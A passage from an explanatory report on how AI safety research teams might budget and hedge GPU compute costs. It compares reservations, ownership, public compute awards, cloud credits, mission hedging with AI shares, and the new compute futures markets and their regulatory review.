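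This compares well with a $3.22 reservation, but few research teams keep a machine constantly busy. At 60% use, each hour of use costs about two-thirds more. Delivery is also slow, and an eight-month wait takes up a third of the two years. The figures omit the cost of the room, the network and maintenance staff. Ownership makes most sense for a group with steady work and a university machine room, and least for a group whose work comes in bursts.

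An award of time on a public machine can help the budget more. If the team wins 150,000 hours that suit its must-run work, it has to buy only 250,000, and its failure price rises from $7.00 to $11.20, the same as the stress price. The team can't count on those hours until it wins the award, so it should apply before deciding how much to reserve.

At a hyperscale cloud that charges four times the neocloud price, $280,000 of credits would buy 25,000 hours, while $280,000 in cash would buy 100,000 at a neocloud. The team should therefore budget credits as hours at the issuing cloud's rate, and use them first because they may expire.

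### Can a funder's AI shares act as a hedge?

A funder might protect its grantees by owning shares that rise when the grantees' work becomes more expensive or more urgent. This is an example of "mission hedging", which the economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out in a 2017 paper on charitable endowments. She argued that a foundation that opposes an industry may do more good by holding extra shares in it than by selling them, the option foundations usually consider. The foundation would then have the most money when the industry, and the harm it does, is growing fastest.

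For AI safety, the argument is that if AI companies do much better than expected, powerful AI is probably arriving sooner, safety work matters more, and compute is probably expensive.

The example shows how limited the protection is against compute prices alone. Suppose the funder keeps a quarter of the team's budget, $700,000, in AI shares instead of cash, and the price of compute doubles to $5.60:

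| Illustrative cause of the doubling | AI shares | Budget | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI booms | Up 50% | $3.15 million | 562,500 |
| No shares held, either cause | – | $2.80 million | 500,000 |
| A conflict cuts off chip supply | Down 50% | $2.45 million | 437,500 |

The shares help in a boom and hurt in a supply shock, when the failure price drops from $7.00 to about $6.13. Even in a boom, they would have to rise fivefold to restore the base case's million hours. The choice of shares also matters, since a funder that had chosen neocloud shares as a hedge in 2026 would have lost on both the shares and the rents.

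A concentrated holding is also riskier than a diversified one, and a funder that expects donations from people with AI wealth may already be too exposed to AI companies. A safety organisation that profits from AI companies also has a conflict of interest when it criticises them or recommends rules that would slow them down. Supporters can reply that a foundation's small holding hardly affects a company, and that an outside manager could run it. That addresses the concern about helping the company, but the holding could still bias the funder's own judgement.

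A large endowment that cares about the overall pace of AI could therefore reasonably consider mission hedging. But it is a poor way for a team with a two-year grant to insure against higher compute rental prices, so the team should not put its compute money in shares.

### How compute futures would work

A futures contract is a more direct hedge. It fixes a price now for a later date. With a cash-settled contract, the buyer receives the difference if the market price ends up above the fixed price and pays the difference if it ends up below.

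CME Group planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October 2026. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, so a small buyer could match its needs closely. The example's team would need 548 contracts to cover 400,000 H100-hours. A customer who isn't a member of the exchange would pay fees of $5.50 to buy each contract and $1.35 to settle it, or about $3,750 in all, plus any broker's fees.

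If the team bought those contracts at $3.22, it could afford as many hours in each case as it could with the reservation. At $5.60 the futures would pay the team $952,000, and at $1.40 they would cost it $728,000. The team would not depend on any one neocloud's survival, because a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral from both.

But as Transformer points out, the futures don't deliver any chips. If the team can buy only 350,000 hours, the futures pay out, but the team still can't complete its must-run work. Futures protect only against high prices, while a reservation also protects against shortages.

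Futures can also drain a team's cash, because the exchange collects losses as they build up, through margin calls. In the favourable case, the team would have to pay up to $728,000, a quarter of its budget, possibly months before it bought any of the cheaper compute. If it couldn't pay, its broker would close the position, and the team would have no protection if prices rose again.

The team also faces basis risk, meaning that the contract may not track the price of the GPUs it rents. CME's indexes measure on-demand rates at neoclouds, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, gives the example of a company that rents H200s in one region and hedges with an index of H100 or B200 prices from many regions. On Ornn's figures for 2026 (H200 rents up 160%, H100 rents up 35%), a team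 that hedged each H200-hour with an H100-hour would have recovered at most about a fifth of its extra cost.

Futures prices may still be useful to planners who never trade, though they aren't pure forecasts. Traders can buy a storable good such as oil today, keep it and deliver it later, which ties its futures price to today's price plus the cost of storage. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. Chmiel summarises a working paper which concludes that compute futures would instead reflect the rent traders expect plus a premium for bearing risk, with long-term rental rates perhaps setting an upper limit. If the futures price for late 2028 were $3.50, a planner with a base case of $2.80 would have good reason to recheck that estimate, but part of the difference could be the risk premium.

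### Why the American launch slipped

CME needed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, to finish reviewing the contracts. In August the CFTC began a public consultation on all such products. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises doubts about whether compute is yet standardised, interchangeable and widely traded enough to support futures. Buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, and a few large companies may be able to influence them.

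The CFTC asks, for instance, how to stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own posted rate or by steering its chips towards or away from a marketplace that the index covers. This concern is serious because existing measures of H100 rents differ so widely. Transformer reports a subtler form of manipulation, in which a provider quotes a high price for its chips and secretly discounts the storage sold with them.

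CME's chief executive objected to the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). On 21 September the regulator nevertheless told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days to 9 November (金融界, 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). The consultation closed on 20 October and drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The review now runs until 8 January 2027.

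Approval seems more likely than not. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that the new market "will power the intelligence economy" (Kutler, 2026). But a team that writes its 2027 budget in December 2026 can't include a product that may arrive late, on different terms, or with few traders.

### Could a small non-profit use them?

Trading did begin in Europe on 3 December 2026, according to two press releases from Perpetuals.com, which supplies the venue's technology and takes a share of its trading fees. The Cypriot regulator licenses the venue under the EU's rules for financial markets. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) lists four quarterly contracts, one each for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They settle in cash against an index of the cost of reserving a chip in the United States for a year.

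The wider choice of chips would reduce the H200 problem. But a team that rents by the hour would have a different mismatch, because on-demand and one-year prices can diverge, as they did in early 2026.

A small non-profit is unlikely to be admitted anyway. *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* describes a market open only to eligible professional participants whom the operator admits as members. The company also lists weak demand and liquidity among its risks. With few traders, a team might be unable to buy contracts for 400,000 hours, or to sell them if its plans changed.

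Kalshi's contracts may be easier to access, but the team would need to check that there was enough trading to fill a position worth more than $1 million. It would also need someone who understands margin, cash to meet margin calls, and a funder that allows grant money to go into derivatives. For most safety groups in December 2026, a reservation with monthly payments is the more practical hedge, and it also gives them access to chips.

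Futures could still help such groups indirectly. A neocloud that can protect itself against falling rents has less reason to demand a large prepayment, and its lenders have less reason to worry. A large funder might also be able to hedge for grantees that can't do so themselves. It could buy futures to cover the combined needs of twenty teams, meet the margin calls from its own reserves, and promise each team extra money if rents rise above an agreed level, though the teams would still have to find the chips.
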